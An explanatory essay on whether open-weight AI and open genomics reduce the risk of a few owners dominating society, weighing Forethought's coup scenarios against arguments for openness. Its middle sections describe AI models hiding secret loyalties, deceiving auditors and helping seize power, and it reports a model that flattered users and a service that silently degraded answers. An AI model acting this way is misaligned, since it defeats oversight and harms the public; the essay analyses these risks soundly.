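# Who controls advanced AI and genomics: does open science reduce the risk of domination by a few owners?

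## What is owned, what can be opened, and what it means for a few to hold power

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) and genomics, the study of complete sets of DNA, both depend on expensive resources that few organisations own. For AI, these are trained models and the computing power behind them. For genomics, they are large collections of DNA sequences linked to health records, patents, models trained on biological sequences, and machines that synthesise DNA. Some people fear that such ownership could let a small group dominate everyone else. A common proposed remedy is open science, which means publishing data, methods, code and tools so that anyone can check and reuse them. Others think this remedy is dangerous or irrelevant. Much of the disagreement involves words such as "open", "control" and "concentration", which each have several meanings.

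### What the owner of an AI model holds

Most current AI systems are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple calculating units joined by connections. The strength of each connection is called a weight. During training, a program feeds the network examples, measures its mistakes and adjusts the weights to reduce them. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), to which more than 100 experts contributed, describes the first long stage of training as weeks or months of work on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Developers then fine-tune the model, which means training it further to change what it does. Fine-tuning can turn a general model into one that reads X-ray images, or teach a model to refuse certain requests, and it takes much less computing power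 than the first stage.

Model weights are a file that is expensive to make and cheap to copy, so an owner who wants to stay the only owner has to keep it secret. It is uncertain how much the law helps. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition of open-source software, takes no stance in its *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* on whether copyright covers weights, and expects the legal system to clarify the matter over time. Secrecy can also fail. In 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model only to researchers and others whom it approved case by case, but the weights leaked onto the public internet a week later, according to *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023). As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of outright theft of weights, though they doubted that AI data centres could hold off the best-resourced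 attackers.

Outsiders can also gain some of a model's ability without its weights through distillation, which means training one model, the "student", on the outputs of another, the "teacher". DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used outputs of its reasoning model R1 to fine-tune another of its models, DeepSeek-V3. Bengio and colleagues give a reported cost of about $10,000 for that step, excluding the initial training. DeepSeek owned both models, but a rival would have to collect the outputs through the owner's service, where the owner can watch for this and cut the rival off. The rival would also need a capable model of its own to train.

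### From closed service to open source

The owner of a closed model keeps its weights, and others can use the model only through the owner's service, if at all. An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download. An open-source model comes with weights, code and enough information about its data for others to study and rebuild it. The table divides these groups into finer steps and shows what each lets an outsider do. The scale and most of the examples come from Bengio and colleagues.

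| Form of release | Use | Inspect | Alter | Rebuild |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed (Flamingo) | No | No | No | No |
| Hosted application (Midjourney v7) | Through the owner's application | Outputs only | No | No |
| Programming interface (Claude 4) | From the user's own software, on the owner's terms | Outputs only | No | No |
| Programming interface with fine-tuning (GPT-5) | As above | Outputs only | Within the owner's limits | No |
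| Open weights (Llama 4, DeepSeek R1) | On the user's own machines | Weights | Yes | No |
| Weights, data and code with use restrictions (BLOOM) | On the user's own machines, within the licence | Weights, data and code | Within the licence | Yes, given enough computing power |
| Fully open (OLMo) | For any purpose | Weights, data and code | Yes | Yes, given enough computing power |

The biggest step in the table is the one to open weights, because an owner can take it at any time but nobody can reverse it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models. In April 2025 the company updated its closed model GPT-4o, then went back to the previous version after outsiders found that the new one flattered users to excess and encouraged self-harm. It cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that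 people download more than three million times a month from a single website. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) lists five properties that set open-weight models apart. More people can get them, users can customise them more deeply, and they run on a user's own hardware, so a hospital, for example, need not send patient data to anyone. The developer can neither withdraw them nor see what people do with them. The first three properties account for most of the claimed benefits of open weights and the last two for much of the worry, and a developer cannot separate them.

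The largest open-weight models are also easier to download than to use. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, point out that serving and fine-tuning them takes substantial computing power and expertise. A person with only a laptop can own a copy of such a model but can't practically run it.

Companies often describe open-weight models as "open source", but the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI requires more than published weights. People must be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. Its makers must publish the weights, the complete code for training and running it, and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. When volunteers tested existing models against the definition, Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and T5 passed, while Llama 2,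 Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral failed because they lacked required components or because of their licence terms. None of the five that passed was near the commercial frontier by then.

Weights alone let outsiders do more than the "superficial fine-tuning" that the Open Source Initiative says they are limited to. Researchers use weights to study how models work inside and to test their safety, and developers use them to adapt models to languages that the original maker neglected. But outsiders who have only the weights cannot trace a bias back to the data it came from, or check whether a model scored well on a test because its training data included the answers. They also cannot build the next version from scratch, so they depend on the original developer's willingness to keep releasing new ones.

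### What there is to own in genomics

DNA stores hereditary information as a sequence of four kinds of chemical unit, written A, C, G and T. A human genome is about three billion letters long. Sequencing machines read the letters into a file that, like an AI model's weights, costs little to copy. Those who hold the file can publish it, license it on conditions or keep it to themselves. Privacy complicates all three choices when the sequence comes from a person.

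A doctor can learn little from a DNA sequence alone. Researchers learn what a stretch of DNA does by comparing thousands of people's sequences with their later health, using biobanks, which store biological samples together with health records. Control of a biobank comes from possessing the freezers and servers, from the terms of donors' consent, and from the contracts that outside researchers sign. Technical skill does not help a rival much, because the records take years to accumulate. Publishing them in full is often illegal. The Open Source Initiative's definition allows the maker of a medical model to withhold patient records if it describes them fully enough for another hospital to assemble a dataset with the same structure from its own patients.

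A gene patent is a time-limited right to stop others from making, using or selling an invention, granted in exchange for publishing how the invention works. It may cover a DNA sequence, a test for a variant or a treatment based on one, though countries differ on whether a sequence isolated from nature counts as an invention. A gene's sequence can therefore be fully public while one company decides who may sell a test for it. A company that keeps information secret instead has no right to stop a rival who finds it independently. Publishing data ends the secrecy but does not remove any patents.

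Genomic models are AI models trained on DNA or other biological sequences to predict their effects or propose new ones. Enformer, from Google's DeepMind laboratory, predicts how strongly a cell will express a gene from the sequence around it. As with other AI models, owners can keep the weights closed or release them; Evo 2's weights, for instance, are open. DNA synthesis is the manufacture of DNA molecules to a written sequence. Suppliers hold their position through machines, patents on the chemistry and unpublished know-how. A laboratory with an open genomic model still depends on these suppliers to turn its sequences into DNA.

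It is hard to tell from existing research which of these assets matters most for power. The Ada Lovelace Institute and Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *DNA.I* (2023), a British study of AI applied to human genomes, found that private investment had gone mainly to companies working on data collection, drug discovery and precision medicine, which tailors treatment to a patient's genes. That fits the idea that data is the scarce asset, though where investors put money is weak evidence of who ends up in control. The study criticised how few researchers had asked who drives the field and what they want from it. It did not cover gene editing or the genomes of pathogens.

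### Market share, control of a tool, and domination

People use "concentration" to mean at least three things, and they often treat evidence of one as proof of another. Market share is a firm's portion of sales or users. Control over use is the ability to decide who may work with a tool and on what terms. Power concentration means that a small group can impose its decisions on society and others cannot check or remove it.

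Market share, exclusive access and domination are different things. A company may sell nine-tenths of all genetic tests and still answer to courts, regulators and voters. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) mentions Anthropic's Mythos, a model the company kept from general release because of what it could do in cyberattacks. Such a model has no public market share, but its owner may have exclusive access, meaning use of a capability that no rival, regulator or public body can match at the time. Exclusive access becomes domination only if the capability can override other people's resistance and the owner uses it before anyone catches up or steps in.

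Arguments for openness contain the same slippage. Tse and colleagues group lower barriers to market entry, wider access for developing regions and decentralised governance under diffusion of power. Concordia AI, a safety organisation, produced their framework jointly with Z.AI, a Chinese company that releases open-weight models and so has an interest in the answer. More competitors in the market for AI applications would be good evidence about market share, but little evidence about whether a government or a laboratory with a stronger unreleased model could get its way.

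People can also have access to a tool without having a say in how it is made and governed. Seger and colleagues separate four things that companies mean by "democratising" AI: spreading its use, development, profits or governance. These can conflict. If the public deliberated and decided that a system was too risky for general use, governing it democratically would mean restricting access. People can also benefit from a tool they cannot use. In Seger and colleagues' example, a small group of authorised users runs a drug-discovery system under controls, and everyone who needs the resulting medicines gets them.

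Open weights give people some say over how a model behaves. Kapoor and colleagues observe that the developer of a closed model alone decides what behaviour is acceptable for everyone who uses it, whereas people who hold the weights can decide differently for their own copy. For a dissident newspaper or a community whose language has few speakers, that may be the power that matters. It does not let them decide what the developer builds next or what anyone else does with the same weights.

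### Uplift and marginal risk

Arguments about misuse rely on two measures of uplift, the ability a tool adds to what a person could do without it. Suppose, using invented figures, that 100 beginners try to repair a slipping bicycle gear. With no help, 20 succeed. With manuals and online videos, 60 do, and with a new AI model as well, 70 do. Compared with no help, the manuals, videos and model together produce 50 extra repairs, and a careless tester might credit the model with all of them. But the model adds only 10 to the 60 repairs that beginners could already manage with the manuals and videos. Researchers make this second comparison in an uplift trial by giving the tool to one group and only the ordinary resources to another.

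Marginal risk is the risk a release adds beyond that from tools and information already available. It depends on uplift, but also on factors the bicycle example leaves out, such as how many people want to do the harm and what defences exist against it. It also depends heavily on the baseline. If a model that anyone can already download helps 69 beginners get a gear working, releasing the new one adds only one more repair. Kapoor and colleagues built a framework for assessing open models around this idea, comparing them with closed models and with older technologies such as web search.

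Bengio and colleagues point out that this method has a weakness, because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. If ten successive models each help three more beginners in every 100 fix the gear, no single release looks important, but together they help 30 more. Each developer may truthfully say that its own model added almost nothing while the total keeps rising.

### Where the positions divide

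Some argue that whoever owns the most capable closed models and genomic tools could use exclusive access to dominate everyone else. Advocates of open science believe that publishing models, data and methods keeps ability, and therefore power, spread among many people. Opponents object that open release gives dangerous tools to people nobody can supervise and cannot be reversed. Supporters of managed access, which lets approved users work with a model or dataset under conditions, want outside scrutiny and shared benefits without release to all. One such scheme, the proposed Biosecurity Data Levels, would set access to biological data according to how much the data could help someone cause harm.

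They disagree on three questions of fact. The first is whether openness disperses power. That depends partly on the open-closed lag, the time it takes the best open-weight model to match what the best closed model could do, and partly on whether people who receive a model have the computing power, data and laboratories to do much with it. The second is how much misuse openness adds beyond what people could already do with material they can find or download. The third is whether openness helps defenders more than attackers, given that both receive the same file on the same day and defenders may need far longer to act on it.

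## The case that owners of closed AI and genomic tools could dominate society

The most detailed argument that a few people could use AI to take over a country is Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. They think a small group, or even one person, could use future AI systems to overthrow the government of an established democracy. These systems would outperform the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy, breaking into computers and persuading people, and could run robots able to replace soldiers and labourers. Davidson and his colleagues noted in April 2025 that many researchers and company leaders thought such systems could plausibly arrive within five to ten years.

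Nobody can carry out an ordinary coup alone, but AI could do the work of the people whom plotters now have to persuade. In episode 46 of the AXRP podcast, Davidson explained how coups work, drawing on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Soldiers want to end up on the winning side, so plotters have to convince them that the coup has already succeeded. They capture a radio station, announce that the generals support them, and hope nobody contradicts them. A minority of an army can win this way because soldiers who oppose the coup can't safely find out how many others agree with them. Even then, the new rulers need the rest of society to cooperate. In Ghana, Davidson said, soldiers who had seized power handed it back to a more democratic government because discontent was so widespread.

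### How AI could replace people who might refuse

Forethought's first risk factor is an AI workforce with a "singular loyalty", meaning that it obeys one leader. This can happen without anyone planning a coup. In one scenario, an army buys robots to replace soldiers during a crisis with a rival power. The developers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state, but never decide which comes first when the two conflict, so the robots sometimes carry out illegal orders that human soldiers might have refused or leaked. Something similar could happen in the civil service, because governments have many legal powers that they lack the staff to use in full. A leader with cheap, obedient AI labour could use those powers selectively against opponents.

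Davidson told AXRP that the leader could succeed with only 10% of military systems loyal to them if the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis. His figures were illustrative, but the idea fits Singh's account, in which a coup succeeds when nobody organises against it.

A leader who cannot openly demand loyalty might secretly build it into an AI model, which would appear to serve its users while working for the leader. Researchers have already trained models that conceal a goal until they have a chance to act on it. In 2025 Forethought considered such deception basic and easy to discover, and thought that adding it to a prominent model would take so much technical work that somebody would notice. Forethought expects this to change once AI systems do AI research. A chief executive whose researchers were all AI systems could tell them to build the loyalty into the next model, which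 could build it into its own successors, until one of them ran military equipment. Auditors would then have to find a loyalty hidden by a system more capable than their own. Detection methods will also improve, however, and Forethought does not claim that hiding a loyalty is inherently easier than finding one.

The third risk factor is exclusive access to AI capabilities that help people seize power. The authors expect access to narrow in two ways. The number of leading developers could shrink as training costs rise, as governments merge projects for security reasons, or as the first company to automate AI research gets far ahead of the others. Fewer people inside each company could also have access. Companies will probably withhold dangerous capabilities from the public and many of their own staff, while senior executives may be able to exempt themselves. Researchers will no longer need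 access once AI systems replace them.

Forethought estimates that by 2030 a company could afford to run millions or even billions of copies of an expert-level system, each working around the clock. The estimate assumes that each copy needs no more computing power than a human brain, which nobody has shown. If everyone had such systems, people could use them to resist anyone who tried to take over. A sole owner could use them to plan campaigns, find gaps in a constitution, hack weapons or invent new ones, while opponents would have no comparable systems.

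Anthropic's handling of its Mythos model was an early case. The company chose which organisations could use the model first to repair their own systems, which gave it some influence but nothing close to domination.

### From the chief executive's office to the seizure of power

The three risk factors can work together. The table follows one company through a coup that depends on secret loyalties and lists what has to be true at each step. The steps come from Forethought, and many of the doubts come from Davidson's conversation on AXRP.

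| Step | Assumption | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| A company's AI systems take over AI research, and its models pull far ahead | AI can do the whole job, and a lead makes itself larger | Rivals may automate at about the same time, and staff who change companies spread ideas |
| The chief executive replaces researchers with AI systems that obey him | The board, staff and regulators fail to stop him | Employees may leak the plan while there are still employees |
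| He has those systems hide a loyalty to him in later models | Nobody can detect it | Someone may invent a better test years later and run it on a stored copy |
| Armed forces adopt weapons that these models design or run | Armies trust autonomous weapons and depend heavily on one developer | Armies check for spies and can buy from several suppliers |
| The loyalty carries over into the weapons | One model can keep control of hundreds of different systems | Other reviewers may notice flaws, and the task may be too hard |
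| He gives the order | The remaining soldiers and officials do nothing effective | People may resist if they can see that others are resisting |

The executive also has to trust his own model. If it can deceive every auditor, it may also be deceiving him, in which case he would be putting the model in charge of the country rather than himself. AXRP's host, Daniel Filan, thought this might deter company leaders. Davidson was less hopeful, replying that a company could keep some tests it had never trained the model to pass, and that companies may already be willing to deploy their models widely despite some risk that the models have aims of their own.

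A series of steps can be fairly unlikely as a whole even when each one looks plausible. If each of the six steps had a 70% chance given the ones before it, the whole series would have a chance of about 12%, though nobody has evidence for numbers like these. Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10%, and called the figure "very made up". He reached it by imagining a couple of doubtful steps with a chance of about 40% each, which multiply to 16%. He then wondered whether he should go higher, since either a company or a president could attempt a coup. His estimate mainly shows that someone who has studied the subject closely considers a coup unlikely but far from negligible.

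A president's route is shorter because it needs no secrecy. He can argue in public that military robots should obey the commander-in-chief, as drones always have. Davidson thinks this would violate the spirit of the US Constitution, but he isn't confident that the text forbids it. The president also wouldn't need a brilliant AI strategist, because the plan is obvious. But he does need the army to replace many soldiers with machines, and he has to win the political fight over whom the machines obey.

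Forethought also describes routes that don't require the state to automate its army. A company with trillions of dollars and a huge robot workforce could convert its factories to make drones, though this would require an enormous and rapid industrial expansion that the government failed to stop in time. A head of state could use exclusive access to AI to win elections, monitor opponents and gradually weaken the courts. This would require much less new technology than the factory route, and elected leaders have already done similar things without AI. Davidson noted that Venezuela was a healthy democracy for decades but was widely regarded as authoritarian by 2020.

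### When states and employers no longer need people

People could also lose power without a coup. Ordinary people have leverage because governments need them to work, pay taxes and staff the state, and employers need their labour. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) summarises a recent argument that strikes, consumer choice and voting may become less effective as AI takes over the labour and thinking that economies and states now get from people.

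Forethought compares this with the "resource curse", in which governments funded by oil or minerals often become less accountable because they depend less on taxing their citizens. A government that lived off taxes on a few AI companies might likewise have less reason to keep its citizens prosperous, and they would have less leverage to resist a leader who dismantled democratic checks. But Norway became rich from oil and stayed democratic, which suggests that a country's institutions when the money arrives matter a great deal. Unlike a fully automated state, though, Norway still needed its people to work.

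A milder version of the problem could arise with much less capable technology. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, argues that market power can turn into "private governance" when a company's contracts and technical choices work like public rules. He sees the greatest danger where four conditions coincide: people need a service to take part in economic or social life, they cannot easily replace the provider, the provider makes decisions out of sight, and nobody can get those decisions reviewed. A worker whose employer uses a purchased AI system to set shifts or recommend dismissals might face all four. Both the worker and the employer may be unable to inspect how the system reached its result. Marciniak does not claim that concentration itself violates anyone's rights, and his review of research does not measure how often the four conditions occur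 together.

Marciniak cites research showing that industrial robots affected workers differently in three countries, so the evidence on past automation does not show workers losing bargaining power everywhere. In the United States, employment and wages fell in the areas most exposed to robots. In Germany, manufacturing jobs disappeared, but total local employment did not fall comparably, partly because service jobs grew. In Japan, cheaper robots increased both robot use and employment because companies expanded their output. However, those robots did a narrow range of tasks, and displaced workers could move to other ones. The economic path to domination requires AI that does nearly all the work people could move to, at a lower cost. If that happened, even a free copy of a model would do little for people whose labour had lost its value, unless they also owned computers to run it on or had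 a claim on the income it produced.

### What genomic ownership could buy

No one appears to have made an argument like Forethought's for genomics, tracing the steps from owning an asset to ruling a country. The case for each of the following routes therefore rests mostly on how the asset works, since little research has directly studied the power it gives its owner. Genomic assets can clearly make their owners rich, but it is much harder to see how they would let a private owner rule anyone.

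#### Linked genetic and health data

A company with the only large collection of DNA linked to health records can charge drug developers for access, or find drug targets that others miss. It can also influence which diseases researchers study and which populations benefit. Customers have little control over who ends up with their data, as 23andMe's customers discovered when the DNA-testing company went bankrupt. Because relatives share long stretches of DNA, a large database can reveal the identity of people who never gave a sample.

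That ability gives power over others mainly when a state has it. A company might embarrass someone or, where the law allows, refuse to insure them. A government can use the same records to find dissidents through their cousins and send police to arrest them. AI adds to this power by finding patterns in records too large for people to study, and by combining genetic data with information such as location and purchases. However, phones are usually far more useful than genomes for tracking people.

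#### Patents and licences

The owner of a patent on an essential test, editing tool or method of making DNA can set its price and decide who may use it. That brings wealth, and sometimes the power to block a line of research. Marciniak's four conditions may all hold for a patient who needs the only test for a disease. But the state grants patents and the courts enforce them. A patent normally lasts 20 years, and many governments can order its owner to license it in an emergency. An owner cannot use a patent against a government that has decided to ignore it, so patents are the weakest of the four routes to domination.

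AI could help a company invent and patent variations on a tool faster than its rivals can, surrounding the tool with patent claims. It could also help the rivals design alternatives that avoid those patents. It is unclear which effect is larger.

#### Private design models

A genomic model trained on experimental data that nobody else has could design better medicines, crops or industrial enzymes than any public model, so the model itself would be a valuable asset. Google DeepMind, for instance, at first let outside scientists use AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of biological molecules, only through a website. Controlling such a model would usually bring its owner wealth and influence over scientists who depend on it.

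Of the four, this route comes closest to Forethought's idea of exclusive access. During an epidemic, a company that alone could design an effective treatment would have leverage over governments, and a state that alone could design biological weapons and defences would have more. Testing the designs in laboratories and making the products in factories would still take time and many people, though better AI could shorten the work, particularly if robots ran the experiments. The company's leverage would last only until someone else developed a treatment or a government seized the factory. The company would have to turn it into permanent power, and there seems to be no developed account of how.

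#### Heritable advantages

Rich parents could buy genetic advantages for their children, who would then pass some of them on. In embryo selection, a clinic creates several embryos, reads their DNA and lets the parents choose one according to a predicted trait. A rough calculation shows how much this can do. Take a genetic score that accounts for 10% of the variation in some trait across a population. Brothers and sisters differ less than strangers do, with about half the variation in the score. The best of ten embryos lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above its family's mean, where a standard deviation is a measure of typical spread. The expected gain in the trait is therefore

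1.54 × √(0.10 ÷ 2) ≈ 0.34 standard deviations.

On a test with a standard deviation of 15 points, that is about five points. The estimate is generous because it assumes that all ten embryos could lead to a birth and that the score works as well within families as between strangers. Five more points could help a child in a competitive school system, but they would not produce a ruling class, since many children conceived naturally would still score higher.

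AI could raise the gain by improving the score, and the owner of the best linked dataset would be well placed to train that AI. But the gain grows with the square root of the share of variation the score accounts for, so quadrupling that share to 40% would only double the gain, to about ten points. Editing embryos could in principle go further, but for traits that depend on thousands of DNA variants with tiny effects, a clinic would have to make a great many changes safely. Many countries also prohibit heritable editing.

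Advantages could accumulate if the same families used these techniques for generations, married each other and kept everyone else out. But this would be far slower than anything in Forethought's scenarios, since each generation takes about 25 years. If AI surpasses the best human experts within a few decades, being somewhat cleverer than other humans will matter less than owning the AI. A lasting genetic elite is more plausible if AI progress falls short of that. Even then, unequal schooling and inherited money would probably do more to keep the same families dominant.

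### How experts rank the danger

Historical data cannot settle how likely AI is to concentrate power, because nothing quite like it has happened. Saeri and colleagues instead asked experts, using the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and then revise their answers. They recruited 272 AI experts from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed all three rounds, which ran between September and November 2025. For each risk within their expertise, participants divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they considered each level over the next five years.

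Power centralisation came fourth of 24 risks by expected severity, with a mean of 3.47 out of 5. The three above it each scored 3.49 and the one below it 3.44, so its exact position means little. On average, the experts gave it an 18% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 if organisations and governments carried on as usual (95% confidence interval roughly 12% to 25%), and an 11% chance if they made practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. In a separate question open to the whole panel, 23.5% named power centralisation among their top three concerns, second to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%.

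The 18% covers more than the chance of a dictatorship. The researchers defined power centralisation broadly enough to include an unfair distribution of AI's benefits. Catastrophic harm could mean a worldwide collapse of democracy or financial losses above $100 billion, which a large shock to employment might cause without affecting elections. The participants may also have been more worried than other experts, since some volunteered and all rated the risks they specialised in. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that domain experts tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. The study is good evidence that people who work on AI risk take concentrated power about as seriously as cyberattacks and weapons, but it provides little evidence about whether a coup of the kind Forethought describes is likely.

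### Rivals, courts and armies

Rival companies are the most obvious check on a company that wants to rule. If several have models of similar ability, each can expose or resist the others. Forethought accepts that the danger is much greater with a single leading developer. Davidson told AXRP that even two independent companies would provide much of the benefit of competition. Each could search the other's models for secret loyalties, and an army could let one company's system control a robot while the other's could shut it down. But he argues that competition may not last, because costs are rising and automated research could turn a small lead into a large one. The company route depends heavily on this prediction, while the president's route does not, since a head of state could demand obedient systems from every supplier.

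Law is a weaker check than it may seem. Coups are illegal everywhere, but laws work only if police, soldiers and officials act on them, and AI might replace those people. Forethought adds that some preparatory steps, such as hiding a loyalty in a model, may not be clearly illegal. Marciniak notes that the European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights binds EU institutions, and member states when they apply EU law, but does not give people a direct claim against every decision of a private company. Other laws, such as those on data protection and competition, do apply to companies. Law is most useful early, while people still run the institutions that enforce it. For example, a rule that no single person may command enough autonomous weapons to stage a coup would be hard to impose on a president who already had them.

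The state's monopoly of force is a bigger obstacle for companies. A government can arrest an executive and cut off the electricity to the company's data centres. Davidson knew of no arms manufacturer that had used its own products to stage a coup, although a US fruit company did arrange one in a poorer country. He suggests this is because weapons have needed soldiers, who don't work for the manufacturer, and because armies buy from several suppliers. Autonomous weapons could remove the need for soldiers, and a dominant AI developer could become the only supplier. But this argument applies only if the state has already handed much of its force to machines that one company designed, or has failed to notice that company building its own army. A government that kept enough human soldiers and several suppliers would remain very hard for a company to overthrow.

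One objection is that governments are a more likely threat than companies, and history supports it. Forethought counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010 in which military or other elites took power by force or the threat of force, while Davidson considers coups by companies rare. A head of state already commands the army, can present each step as legitimate and need not hide an AI system's loyalty from auditors. Davidson sees a very large risk that leaders of countries that are already fairly autocratic, such as China and Russia, will use AI to make their positions permanent.

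Forethought agrees that governments are a danger, and names heads of state and military officials alongside company leaders as the people most likely to attempt a coup. But if governments are the greater threat, taking AI away from private owners could make matters worse. A company can check a president's power by refusing to give him an unrestricted model, which a nationalised laboratory could not do. Forethought therefore opposes merging AI development into a single government project unless other dangers make it necessary, and wants several independent institutions to have access to the most powerful capabilities.

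## The case that open science keeps power spread out

Advocates of open science would go further than Forethought's several institutions and let everyone have a copy of the most powerful AI. They seldom set out their argument step by step, but it amounts to this:

1. A small group can impose its decisions on society only if other people lack the means to refuse or resist.
2. When developers publish their models and biological tools, anyone can get them.
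3. People who can get these tools have the means to refuse or resist.
4. So when developers publish their models and tools, no small group can impose its decisions on society.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and the second premise is nearly true by definition when the thing published is a file. The third premise is much harder to establish, and advocates defend it with several claims. Users who can leave a supplier don't have to accept its terms. Rivals can build on what a developer has released, and outsiders can check what an owner says about its product. If many people hold copies, no single theft, breakdown or corrupt executive can take a tool away from everyone. Advocates also hold that knowledge the public has paid for should stay public.

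These claims need different kinds of release.

| Claim | What open weights provide | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Users can leave | A model to move to, on hardware they own or rent | Records and software tied to the old supplier |
| Rivals can build on releases | A starting point for fine-tuned products | The data and code for training a successor |
| Outsiders can check | Tests of how the model behaves and works inside | Checks on what went into it |
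| No single point of failure | Copies that nobody can withdraw | Separately trained models without the same flaws |
| Public knowledge stays public | The finished model | The methods and data behind it |

Open weights are enough to let users leave a supplier and to keep copies in many hands. The claim about public knowledge requires full open source, as does much of what advocates hope rivals and outside checks will achieve.

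### The July 2026 letter and its signatories

Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (24 July 2026), which many other companies signed, argues that open weights let businesses, universities and public bodies adapt advanced AI without training a model from scratch or paying top prices for routine tasks. In the signatories' view, competition would then spread the gains from AI, and customers could control their own data and avoid dependence on one supplier. They also consider closed models themselves dangerous, because outsiders may not notice their faults and a failure at one of a few providers could affect everyone.

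The letter calls on the US government to widen access to computing power, pay for shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. It also calls on the government not to treat distillation in general as theft. The letter concerns open weights, not full open source, and doesn't commit anyone to releasing anything.

The signatories concede that developers lose control of weights once they release them, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They reply that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of similar ability. They cite the success of open-source software but offer no measurements of whether defenders benefit more than attackers. The comparison with software is imperfect because a repair to a web server protects whoever installs it, while a safer version of a model doesn't protect anyone from a person who deliberately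 keeps the old one.

Raffi Krikorian, chief technology officer of Firefox maker Mozilla, which signed the letter, gives a better answer in *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* (2026). He points out that a company that keeps its model closed can cut off only its own customers. People who want to cause harm can still use one of the two million open models already available on a single website. His answer is strong for abilities those models already have, but it barely applies to a closed model that can do something they can't.

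The open-weights letter appeared four days after reports that the Trump administration was reviving a push to ban Chinese models. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* reported that none of the first 25 signatories sold access to a leading closed model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were missing, and The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* observed that they would gain most from a crackdown. The list then grew quickly. By 2 August, Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) counted 235 signatories, including OpenAI. Google, Amazon and SpaceX also signed. Anthropic did not sign and published a reply.

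Most signatories have something to gain. Nvidia sells chips to whoever runs a model, and Microsoft, Amazon and CoreWeave rent out the computers. Hugging Face distributes open models, Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator invest in start-ups that build on them, and firms such as Uber and DoorDash would like cheaper AI. OpenAI and Google gave up little by signing, since they can release some models and keep their best ones closed. These interests don't make the argument wrong, but they may explain why the signatories worry about a few companies owning the models and say less about a few owning the chips and data centres. If the government paid for wider access to computing power, some of the money would probably go to the signatories.

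Openness can also serve a state's ambitions. Fortune (2026) noted that Xi Jinping was making a similar case for openness on China's behalf, and Krikorian describes China as using open models to spread its technology across world markets. A country whose free models are widely built upon may gain influence over how others use AI, even though it no longer controls the copies.

### How safety rules could concentrate power

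In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, Jeremy Howard (2023), a co-founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, argued that rules meant to make AI safe could create dangerous concentrations of power. He was responding to a white paper that proposed safety standards for the most advanced models and possibly licences for their developers.

He argues that because these models are general-purpose tools, an AI developer can't guarantee that nobody will misuse its model, just as a computer maker can't guarantee that nobody will write a blackmail threat on its machines. If the law demands such a guarantee, the developer has to keep the model in-house and sell a restricted service. Its staff can still fine-tune the full model, study its inner workings and use it to build a better one, so outsiders fall further behind. Anyone who wants power then has a reason to train a similar model,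 steal one, or get a job at the company or the licensing board. The rich and the unscrupulous end up with full access, while law-abiding people have only the restricted service.

Howard would instead regulate how people use AI. Users would be liable for harm and would have to disclose when they connected AI to sensitive infrastructure, and governments would directly secure places such as chemical laboratories.

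Howard thinks model weights are so easy to copy that controlling them is pointless, but he also fears that control will leave them with a privileged few. Both can be true only if stolen copies reach criminals and rich organisations but not everyone else.

Cost estimates have also risen. Howard thought training a leading model would cost about $100 million, which thousands of companies could afford. Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, which signed the July letter, now puts the full cost in the billions. A cost that high makes it less likely that many organisations will train their own models, but it strengthens Howard's fear that few will have full access.

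In June 2026, in a thread that Willison quoted, Howard still argued that people should open up and democratise the use of AI to improve AI rather than slow it down. He added that if the company with the best model calls for a slowdown, it should make sure it can't use that model itself. This is a fair test of such calls, because a slowdown that exempts the leader would increase its lead.

In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski worries that companies may take this kind of control without any law. Konwinski describes an Anthropic policy that allowed its product to silently give worse answers to users who seemed to be training competing AI systems. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers criticised it. Konwinski objects less to the policy than to the company's assumption that it had the right to decide. The episode also supports the claim about outside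 checks, since customers of a closed service cannot easily tell whether the owner has altered what they receive. If a hospital runs a model on its own machines, the developer cannot quietly alter it.

Konwinski takes the risks of cyberattacks and biological weapons seriously and does not want openness regardless of the danger. He compares AI safety to aviation and medicine, which improved because many people could find mistakes and challenge assumptions. Universities produced many of the discoveries behind modern AI, yet their researchers can barely get access to the best systems. He proposes a research commons, an institution that would give independent scientists leading models and large amounts of computing power. Governments, charities and companies would fund it. He accepts that its budget would not match those of the largest laboratories.

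### Open biology

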